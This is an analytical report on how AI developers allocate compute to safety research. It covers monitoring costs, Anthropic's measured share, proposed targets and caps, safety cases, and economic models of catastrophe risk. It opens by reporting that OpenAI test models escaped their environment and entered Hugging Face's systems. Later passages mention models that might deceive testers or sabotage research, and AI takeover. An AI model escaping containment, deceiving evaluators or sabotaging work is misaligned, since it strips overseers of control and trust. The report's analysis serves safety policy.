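Monitoring AI agents can take far more compute than running a misuse filter. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI announced in August 2026 for its riskiest work. The month before, OpenAI models that the company was testing for offensive hacking skills had escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

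The monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. This is a different measure from the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged in 2023. For every 1,000 chip-hours of covered work, monitoring uses about 200 more, or a sixth of the combined 1,200. Its share of all OpenAI's compute depends on how much work the system covers. If the covered work uses 10 percent of the company's compute, monitoring it uses an amount equal to another 2 percent. Monitoring would equal 20 percent of the rest of the company's compute only if the system covered everything.

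An overhead like this could easily exceed the budget for safety research. If Dean and Larsen's invented company used a similar system to monitor half of its capability research, the monitoring would need 6.4 units of compute, compared with 4 for all its safety research. If monitoring counted as safety work, the company could also report more safety compute just by doing more of the capability research that it monitors.

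For that reason, a developer can fairly count the monitoring of research agents as part of the effort spent on capability research, much as a builder counts scaffolding as part of the cost of a building. A developer can still honestly call it safety work if it reports the monitoring separately and states how much work the monitors cover. Each monitoring entry in Dean and Larsen's log links to the work being monitored, so a developer using the log would have both figures.

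### Anthropic's measurement of one week

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety research. It published the figure with its measurements of research automation and agent oversight. The release came days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if such coordination happens.

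IT之家 reports that Anthropic's 6 percent estimate leaves out work that advances both capability and safety, and a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for these reasons. The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers, so the closest match in the table above is the 5.9 percent. If research took 68 percent of Anthropic's compute, as in the illustration, the 6 percent would be about 4 percent of all the compute the company used that week.

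News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven research's share of research compute, while IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. IT之家's version is probably right, because it gives a fuller account of how Anthropic counted. If so, safety's share of the AI-driven work was twice its share of research as a whole, and the 12 percent doesn't show how much of Anthropic's research compute AI-driven work uses.

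A single week can't show a trend, and it may not be typical. Safety testing tends to cluster before a release. Suppose a developer devotes 4 percent of research compute to safety in twelve weeks of a quarter and 16 percent in the week before it launches a model. Its average is just under 5 percent, but it could report 4 or 16 depending on the week it picks. A large training run would instead lower the figure for the weeks it ran. Anthropic chose the week and did the sorting itself, and it published the result two months later. This doesn't suggest that the 6 percent is wrong, but a reader can't tell whether the figure for April would have been 3 or 9.

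Frequent reports on a fixed schedule would solve most of this. Dean and Larsen suggest one every two weeks, covering all compute used since the last one. Anthropic describes its metrics as prototypes and hopes to keep publishing them. It says comparisons between companies still need a common method and independent checks, and it plans to have outside evaluators working inside the company do the checks. Until then, a rival that reported 10 percent might be doing more safety research than Anthropic, or it might just be counting its classifiers as safety research.

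### Comparing compute with people and money

Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley). Every job on a chip leaves a record. People's time is harder to measure, since a researcher may spend the morning on a safety test and the afternoon improving the model that failed it. A company can also raise its safety headcount by changing job titles. Recent staff figures are scarce, and the figure of about 25 for OpenAI's Superalignment team dates from 2024 and covers only that team.

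Spending measures chips and salaries in the same unit, but at a frontier developer chips probably account for most of the total. By Josh You's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research took 68 percent of that and safety research took 6 percent of the research, safety research used about $400 million of compute. A team of 200 people who each cost the company $1 million a year would add $50 million that quarter. These figures are rough and rest on assumptions, but they suggest that safety's share of spending would be close to its share of compute, with some added uncertainty about how to price a chip-hour.

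Head count gives information that the other measures don't, and it can differ widely from the compute share. This is because researchers and chips are complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. In the extreme case, each researcher can use a fixed number of chips, and any beyond that add nothing. If *L* is the number of researchers, *K* the number of chips and *k* the number of chips each researcher can use, the amount of research is the smaller of *L* and *K*/*k*.

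A developer might have 400 capability researchers who can each use 200 chips and 100 safety researchers who can each use 20. If it gives every researcher as many chips as they can use, capability gets 80,000 and safety gets 2,000. Safety then has 20 percent of the researchers and 2.4 percent of the compute. Doubling safety's chips would raise its share of compute to 4.8 percent without producing any more research. Halving them would lower the share by only 1.2 percentage points, to 1.2 percent, but would cut safety research in half.

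Real research is more flexible than this, because a team with more chips can run larger experiments or try more ideas at once, and a team with fewer can work on smaller models. But the example supports Anthropic's point that a low compute share need not mean low effort. It also shows how far AI agents could weaken that defence. If agents let each safety researcher use 200 chips instead of 20, the same 100 people could use 20,000 chips. The 2,000 they have would be a tenth of that, although their share of compute hasn't changed.

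A developer can find out whether its safety teams are short of compute by recording how much they ask for, how much they get and how long they wait. The refused requests at OpenAI were better evidence of a shortage than any percentage, because they came from people with experiments ready to run. Teams may ask for more than they need once they know someone is counting, so a reviewer would have to look at the proposed experiments as well as the totals. A safety team that gets all the compute it asks for may still be too small, in which case the developer needs to hire more people before extra compute will help much.

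## Judging the percentages that have been proposed

In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety research. Several groups have called for much larger shares, usually a quarter or a third. The proposed percentages are similar, but they are shares of different totals, and the resources would come from different places. A developer could end up doing nine times as much capability research under one of these proposals as under another.

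### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known proposal, which is that major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors included several of the most cited researchers in AI. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024.

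The proposed one-third share applies to research spending, which excludes the cost of serving customers. A company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research, including $200 million on safety, could comply by moving $800 million from capability research to safety. To comply without cutting capability research, it would have to add $1.2 billion to safety, for a total of $1.4 billion out of $4.2 billion. A public funder with a $300 million AI programme would need to spend $100 million on safety.

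The research problems that count towards the proposed third include honesty, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities, but also reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks. A developer that counted all of this work would reach a third sooner than one that counted only research on making its own models safe.

Bengio and colleagues argued that bigger models won't solve these problems on their own, and that few researchers work on them. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and argued that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. These are good reasons for a large increase, but they would support a fifth or a half about as well as a third. Their only hint about the size is that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", although capability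 research would still get up to twice as much as safety. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, called a third "the minimum" in the University of Oxford's press release about the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. The figure is best read as a judgment about priorities.

### Seventy percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety work

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways for the US government to slow AI development. One would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety work that it publishes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the proposals in August 2026, just after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for the tools to slow development. The group wrote up the proposals in about a week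 and called them tentative.

That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, including capability research, so almost all of the reallocated compute would come from capability research. If Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company is typical, customers would get much more compute than they do now.

Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the 25 percent of compute, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its rivals, and outsiders could spot flagrant cheating.

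A publication requirement avoids much of the trouble of classifying research, but not all of it. Some safety work produces results that nobody should publish, such as a test of how well a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so someone would still have to decide which work is exempt. Publishing a better training method also takes away one company's advantage, but the whole industry can still use the method. And a company could meet the requirement with published work that is of little use to anyone.

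Lifland and colleagues offer 70 and 25 percent as examples of minimums. They want the government to measure how capable the leading models are and adjust the minimums accordingly. If models kept improving too fast, the government could raise the share for customers or safety, so the starting numbers matter less than they would in a permanent rule.

### A 15 percent cap on capability research

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed limiting capability research directly and letting the company decide how to use the rest of its compute. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year, by which they mean a period when AI systems do the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable,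 such as an international agreement.

By a rough calculation, a delay of a year is plausible. In the hypothetical company, capability research takes 66 percent of all compute, including the customer conversations that feed back into training. Cutting that share to 15 percent leaves capability research with less than a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have. If the company's total compute triples every year, capability research reaches each level of compute about 16 months later than it otherwise would. If the total doubles every six months, the lag is about 13 months. Progress also depends on new ideas and better AI assistants, so the true delay could be quite different.

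The cap sets no minimum for safety. Dean and Larsen show how their invented company might look with the capability share cut to 20 percent. Capability research loses 45 of the company's 100 units, of which 31 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to other research. Safety research could therefore grow from 4 units to at most 11. Because customers pay, real companies would also have a strong reason to favour them.

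### A quarter of compute at a set capability level

The other proposal from November 2026 ties the safety share to AI capability. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The share would keep rising after 205. The strongest public model scored 169 at the time of the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Developers would pay, either voluntarily or under government pressure.

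The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where, according to ptd, safety often takes at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The midpoint of that range is 25. For the timing, ptd compares the damage from Chernobyl, about $700 billion, with the $3 billion to $6 billion lost in the Binance theft, which ptd calls arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. On those assumptions, an AI attack would do as much damage as Chernobyl after about seven doublings, at a score between 203 and 208.

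The comparison with nuclear plants is weak. Their capital costs include things like containment buildings and backup cooling, which engineers already know how to build. The closest equivalent in AI is safeguard operations, but much of what AI developers need is research on unsolved problems. Nuclear builders also work out what the plant must withstand and then spend what that requires, rather than starting from a percentage. If containment buildings became cheaper, the safety share would fall and the plant would be just as safe.

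The doubling rule is weaker still. It relies on an older finding that a 5-point rise on the index went with a doubling in the length of task AI can complete, but longer tasks are not the same as greater danger. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. ptd also says that 25 percent is obviously not enough at an index score of 205, since the AI Futures Project expects AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work at about 210. The post's more serious argument is the political one that developers might agree to 25 percent, and that a stricter commitment would be easier to get once they had made a concrete one with a trigger. That is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the number being 25.

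### The same company under each proposal

The table applies the four proposals to Dean and Larsen's invented company, treating the research budget as if it were all compute. Figures are percentages of the company's total compute.

| Proposal | Safety research | Capability research | Who gives up compute |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No change | 4 | 64 | Nobody |
| A third of research budgets | 23 | 45 | Capability research |
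| 70 percent for customers, 25 for published safety work | At least 25 | At most 5 | Capability research |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | No minimum | At most 15 | Capability research |
| 25 percent at a score of 205 | 25 | 43 to 64 | Capability research, customers or both |

The two proposals for 25 percent give safety the same amount of compute, but one leaves capability research at least eight times as much as the other. If the developer took the 21 extra units from customers, it would meet ptd's target without slowing capability research. The company in this example uses 21 percent of its compute to serve customers, so it could just about do this, but it would have no business left. A safety share alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a developer's models improve, and a commitment should also specify where the compute will come from. Gan built a model of AI development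 around the choice of where to take it from.

### What percentages do well

A percentage is easy to understand. A board can compare one number with a target every quarter, and an employee can tell whether the company has missed it. If the percentage is of current compute, the safety allocation also grows with the company. The allocation in OpenAI's 2023 pledge would not grow this way because its base was fixed.

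An auditor with good records can also check a percentage without deciding how dangerous a model is. Two directors may disagree about the chance of a catastrophe and still agree on whether safety teams used 10 percent of the chips. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) worries that regulators judging complicated arguments about safety could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Regulators would have less room to do that with a percentage, at least once they have settled which work counts as safety work.

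A percentage also takes effect before anyone has proved there is a danger. That suits research, because a developer that waits for a dangerous model before studying how to control it will probably have too little time.

### What percentages miss

A developer can meet a spending target without learning anything. Suppose a safety team finds a way to run its tests with a tenth of the chips. The company is better off, but its safety share falls, and a manager with a target has to find other ways to use the chips. Medical research has similar problems with spending targets, but a trial eventually shows whether the drug works. Safety research on future models may not get such a clear test until those models exist.

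The incentive to relabel work grows with the distance between the target and current practice. Raising safety's share of research compute from 6 percent to 33 percent would disrupt a large part of the company, while reclassifying mixed research takes almost no effort. Dean and Larsen point out that misclassified capability research can end up in a report without anyone intending to deceive, if each team takes a generous view of its own project.

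Safety teams may also be unable to use so much compute quickly. At the invented company, raising safety's share from 4 to 25 percent multiplies safety compute by about six, or by nearly nineteen if total compute triples in the same year. Leike said in 2023 that none of the existing alignment methods was ready to run at scale, and a sudden large increase in chips would probably have led to many poor experiments.

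A developer could expand its safety work by reassigning staff. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops capability research on its own terms and moves the staff to alignment and product work. Those researchers would already know how to run large experiments, though not necessarily which safety questions to ask. AI agents could also do some of the work. Even so, a target that rises over several years seems more sensible than an immediate jump. Doubling a 4 percent share every year would take it past 25 percent in the third year.

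The most serious objection is that a percentage is not tied to how dangerous a developer's models are. The same figure applies to a company whose models can barely write a working program and to one whose models can break into a hospital's computers. A percentage also does not limit capability research, since a developer that gives safety 25 percent of a total that triples every year can triple its capability research every year too. ptd's trigger partly addresses the first problem, because the safety share rises as models become more capable, but it does not limit the growth of capability research.

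### Limits, conditions and proof of safety

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the abilities to develop new AI safely, to judge how risky a development is, and to hold back when necessary. A safety share mainly supports safe development. A cap on capability research provides some restraint whether or not anyone has judged the risk correctly. Rules that make a developer stop at a certain danger level rely heavily on that judgment.

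**Limits on capability research.** A cap slows a developer more directly than a safety share does, but it also makes mislabelling more valuable. A company that files capability research as safety looks better than it is under a safety target, and under a cap it can also move faster. One of Westover's suggested limits is 10 percent of a company's compute spending at the end of 2026. A fixed base like this makes a cap stricter as the company grows, whereas it weakened OpenAI's safety pledge. If compute spending doubled every six months, the limit would fall to 2.5 percent of the total by the end of 2027.

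A waiting period instead bars a developer from using a new model for AI research until some months after the model is finished. Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine months. The delay slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and it gives staff time to discover whether a model is sabotaging their work before they rely on it. The rule still requires records of how the company uses its compute because, as Lifland points out, a developer could otherwise break it on unmonitored chips.

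**Conditions tied to capability or risk.** Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to write rules that tighten automatically when AI passes certain milestones and relax if progress is slow. Until such rules exist, they asked companies for "if-then" commitments, which name a dangerous ability and the safety measures that will follow if a model turns out to have it. Many developers have since published such policies. Christopher Painter, policy director at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls the thresholds conditional red lines. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), he values them because they give companies a roadmap for keeping safety and security in step with AI's abilities.

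Unlike a fixed percentage, such a rule requires little of a company whose models are harmless and a lot of one whose models are dangerous. But it depends on noticing the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because a slightly different setting or some extra training may bring out an ability that the tests missed. They therefore want large safety margins.

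A government could also limit the risk itself. Lifland and colleagues give the example of requiring each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1 percent per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company would then have a reason to choose a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient, and it could move faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety. They think this is the best system if governments can run it well. But for a company that stays at the limit, 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent a year. Nobody can currently measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 3, so the results would depend heavily on who made the estimates.

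The strictest condition requires a developer to show that a model is safe before continuing. This usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system will keep risks within acceptable limits. Aviation and medical-device companies already produce safety cases. Bengio and colleagues favoured them because they put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows its systems best. Bengio and colleagues also noted that people who disagree about how powerful AI will become can still agree to require safety cases, since it is easy to show that a weak model is safe.

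With this kind of rule, nobody has to choose a safety share in advance. A developer that wants to proceed has to spend whatever it takes to produce the evidence, much as the builder of a nuclear plant has to meet the standard before opening it. Finding a cheaper way to make models safe would help the company instead of lowering its score.

Westover argues that this can't work yet, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgment while under heavy pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on much as before, but with official approval. Rules about releasing models also miss other dangers. Someone could steal a company's most powerful model, or the recipe for it, even if the company never releases it. Westover also accepts that a rule like this could instead hold companies back for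 too long and let an adversary get ahead.

### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes conditions on AI development rather than a percentage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that careful choices can make it very small. He wants to slow development but thinks a full stop is neither possible nor desirable, since AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not get it first. His outline for US legislation includes risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. He would pace development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match.

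The AI Futures Project replied the next day with *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how promising that approach is compared with caps on research compute, largely for Westover's reasons. He also doubts that a slowdown in one country can make the risk very small, because he thinks solving alignment will take many years and the US lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement.

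Despite this disagreement, Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. He welcomes Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, although he wants a longer one. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, Amodei's waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own experiment with a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. A six-week delay to one pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

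These estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants a much larger slowdown. They are still useful for comparing the measures, and they suggest that a cap at 15 percent would do far more than any step Anthropic has taken. Amodei has a commercial reason to prefer conditions to a cap, since Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that improves AI and a cap would immediately restrict that work. But his preference also has a sound basis, because a cap applies equally to a developer with excellent safeguards and one with none, and so gives neither a reason to improve them.

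Westover's criticism of safety cases is convincing for now, particularly for models that might be able to deceive their testers. It applies less to narrower questions that developers can already test fairly well, such as whether a misuse filter stops most attempts to get help with a weapon. A developer could reasonably make such tests a condition of release while also putting a fixed cap on capability research. Someone still has to do the research that would make stronger safety cases possible, and neither the cap nor the release condition determines how much compute that research needs.

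## Calculating a share from returns and costs

A developer can work out how much compute safety research deserves by comparing the harm the next unit would prevent there with the money it would earn elsewhere. The developer should keep moving compute to safety as long as the harm avoided is worth more than the earnings given up, and stop when the two are equal. Economists call this a marginal rule because it depends on the return from the next unit, not the average return on all the compute used so far.

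In symbols, let *P*(*s*) be the chance of a disaster when safety has a share *s* of compute, *D* the damage the disaster would do, and *c* the earnings lost by moving one more percentage point. The best share is the one where

−*P*′(*s*) × *D* = *c*

Here −*P*′(*s*) is how much one more point lowers the chance of disaster. Suppose the next point would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, avoiding $2 billion in expected harm. If the same compute would have earned $1 billion from customers, the developer should move it to safety and then repeat the comparison for the next point. Researchers usually run their best experiments first, so each point tends to avoid less harm than the one before.

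The rule can mislead when returns come in lumps. If a test of a monitoring method needs 1,000 chips to work at all, the first 999 achieve nothing, and a developer that judged chips one at a time would never start. It should compare the value of the whole experiment with its total cost.

### What the compute would earn elsewhere

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the cost side. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Gan calculates from the company's filing that at most 27 percent of that spending, or about $2.4 billion, served paying customers. Each dollar of compute used for customers therefore brought in at least $6.70 on average. The next dollar would probably bring in less, and the company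 also has to pay staff and other costs out of this revenue.

Dividing revenue by all compute spending gives a much lower ratio, 1.72 in the third quarter. Sacra, which researches private companies, warns that this ratio doesn't show the margin on serving customers, because the spending covers other uses too. Extra compute can cost more than the average. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and went from an operating profit to a loss. A developer that would have to rent more chips to expand its safety work should use the price of those chips in its calculation.

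Compute used for capability research earns no immediate revenue, so its value is harder to estimate. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute above the revenue it would earn from customers, because the company keeps most of its compute for other uses despite unmet demand. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which matters much more to the company than to everyone else.

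### Jones's calculation for a whole country

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the marginal rule to the United States. People divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. That risk arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. People should spend on safety until the satisfaction they lose by consuming a little less equals the value of a slightly better chance of living on. Jones rearranges this condition as

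*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk, and *η* is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, *v*, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times average consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and an *η* of 0.01, the right side comes to 1.8 percent.

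The full model starts from a 1 percent risk and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Returns diminish quickly, with the first 1 percent of GDP a year removing 6.7 percent of the original removable risk and another 1 percent removing only about 2.2 percent once spending has reached 15.8 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and in a third of the simulations it was zero.

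These shares look too high on the paper's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the effect of ten years' spending. Counting the cost of all ten years lowers the 1.8 percent to about 0.2 percent, and in the full model the best amount to spend at a 1 percent risk is zero.

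Heavy spending is still justified at higher risks. Jones quotes a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, with all ten years' costs included and the other assumptions unchanged, the best share is about 8 percent of GDP. If one future generation is also counted, about 3 percent of GDP would be justified even at a 1 percent risk.

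In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even when the estimated risk is around 1 percent, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. That is the most the planner would give up for guaranteed safety, so it doesn't give the right budget for research that may fail. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume a misaligned AI would harm people, without explaining what incentive it would have to do so.

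The share a company calculates also depends on whose losses it counts. At $10 million a life, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point for 340 million Americans is worth $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that counted only its own destruction would value the same cut at $10 billion, or 3,400 times less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity", which supports using a value closer to the larger figure.

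### Gan's research clock

Jones calculates a share of national income, while Gan's model calculates how one developer should divide its chips. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that fully automates coding and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. With the reference split (50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety, 45 percent customers), the period lasts 18 months. A regulator then changes the split to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may not reduce service to customers by more than a set amount or delay any new capability by more than 12 months.

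Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and advances at the pace

pace = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *x* is the share of compute in capability research and *K* is the developer's total compute. The factor *φ* rises tenfold over the period as the models improve. Because of the square root, a developer that halves its research share still advances at 71 percent of the pace. If total compute stayed the same, the 18 months would become 25.5.

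But total compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. Gan therefore measures progress by accumulated research capacity. At full speed, the developer needs 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83 units, to finish. A developer with half the research share accumulates capacity at 71 percent of the rate and finishes at the month *t* where

0.71 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) = 1.83

This gives *t* = 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay is shorter than 7.5 months because the slowed developer does its later research with more chips. Taking the first percentage point from capability research delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days, and each further point adds a slightly longer delay.

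### Danger, learning and diminishing returns

At any moment before a catastrophe, the danger per month is

danger = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

*h* is the danger from having a model of capability *F* in use for a month, and *k* is the danger from training a stronger one. Slowing down increases the danger from use because the developer spends more months at each level, but the developer still has to take the same training steps. Safety knowledge, *S*, lowers both dangers in the same proportion. If the danger adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

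Safety knowledge grows each month by 0.086 × *y*(*s*), where

*y*(*s*) = 1/2 + 1/2 · √(*s* / 5%)

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share only doubles this half. The table shows the results for several safety shares, including the one-quarter and one-third shares that other proposals call for.

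| Safety share | Learning, compared with a 5 percent share | Added by the next percentage point | Months needed to halve the danger |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | – | 4.8% | 8.0 |
| 10% | +21% | 3.5% | 6.7 |
| 14.77% | +36% | 2.9% | 5.9 |
| 25% | +62% | 2.2% | 5.0 |
| 33.3% | +79% | 1.9% | 4.5 |

Giving safety more compute produces a less than proportional gain in knowledge. A developer that gives safety 5 percent of its compute would need to give it 45 percent to learn twice as fast. Raising the share from a quarter to a third speeds up learning by only about 11 percent. A higher share can still be worthwhile if the danger is large enough.

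### Customers or capability research

If the compute for safety comes from serving customers, every new capability still arrives on time, but customers get less service until the takeoff period ends. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when capability research finishes.

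Gan compares taking compute from capability research with taking it from customers, for a developer that already gives safety 14.77 percent of its compute and customers 35.2 percent. Taking it from research reduces danger by 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers. Whether that justifies the service customers lose depends on who can use the released chips. If customers can use all of them, they will end up with 95 percent of the developer's compute, so they lose a lot of service during a delay. Taking compute from research then makes them lose about 1.7 times as much service as taking it from them directly, which is the better choice in this case. If customers can't use any of the released chips, they stay at 45 percent and lose much less from a delay, so capability research should contribute.

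If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of compute once the takeoff period ends, a developer gives up less by taking extra safety compute from them than from capability research. Below that break-even point, the reverse is true. Nobody can be sure which side of it a real developer is on. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed itself to billions of dollars of compute while its customers can leave at any time, so it might not find buyers for the chips it releases.

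This uncertainty may not matter for Anthropic, judging by its accounts. The break-even point rises with the share of compute already in capability research, because a developer with a lot of research compute loses less time by giving up one percentage point. Once capability research has more than about 64 percent of compute, the break-even point passes 95 percent, which is the most customers could ever use. (The closeness of this 64 percent to the 63.5 is a coincidence.) At least 62 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to things other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. On the 2026 figure, extra safety compute should come from capability research no matter how much customers could use.

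However, the 73 percent includes free users, the company's internal use of its models and some safety work, as well as capability research. If those other uses took more than about nine percentage points, the research share would be below 64 percent. Gan also cites Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's, so other developers could well get a different answer.

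### Why early spending does more

A developer can also change its safety share over the takeoff period. Gan compares schedules that all reduce customers' service over the period by 11.5 percent, or about two months' worth. Capability research's share stays at 50 percent throughout.

| Safety share over the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---:|
| 5 percent throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7% |
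| 25.8 percent until *F* reaches 0.3, then 5 percent | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps, from over a third down to 5 percent at *F* = 0.5 | 51.0% |

"Early" here means most of the 18 months, because progress speeds up so much. By Gan's formula, capability takes about 12 months to reach 0.3 and about 15 to reach the halfway point. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of capability development, which takes only the last three months. Knowledge gained in the first year therefore protects against nearly all of the danger. Gaining it then also takes less away from customers, because the developer starts with an eighth of the compute it will have at the end, and its models are weaker.

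Some of this advantage comes from the model's assumption that a safety team learns as much from a quarter of a small fleet of chips as from a quarter of a fleet eight times larger. The team therefore appears to learn more per chip early on, when the fleet is small. If learning from compute instead grew with the square root of the fleet, compute growth would no longer be a reason to spend early, although the other reasons would remain.

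Lifland and colleagues care most about slowing down late in the takeoff period, when the risk is higher and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's baseline, better models make capability research ten times as productive but don't make safety research any more productive, which is hard to defend if AI agents do both. Safety research would have to become more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period before shifting safety compute later, relative to customer use, could be worthwhile. If agents speed up safety research as much as capability research, the tenfold gain would exceed that threshold.

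### From 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14

The best schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same schedule lowers it to 14 percent. The total danger *H* falls by about 49 percent in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

The starting probabilities and the effect of safety research are assumptions. Lifland and colleagues offered the 75 percent "for the sake of example", and Gan took the 25 percent from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Lifland and colleagues also guessed that a system of safety cases might reduce the 75 percent to around 40. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set how fast safety research lowers the danger. If the pause reduced the probability only to 50 percent, the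 best schedule would result in a probability of 58 percent instead of 51. If it reduced the probability to 30 percent, the result would be 43.

The model's safety share of 14.77 percent follows from the limit on what customers may lose, which Gan set at 11.5 percent of their service, rather than from the marginal rule. Higher limits would allow a constant safety share of about 31 or 46 percent. The first 11.5 percent of lost service lowers the probability of catastrophe by 17.3 percentage points, the next 23 percent by another 16.8, and the next 34.6 percent by only 9.7. To choose a limit, the regulator has to put a value on each point of reduced probability.

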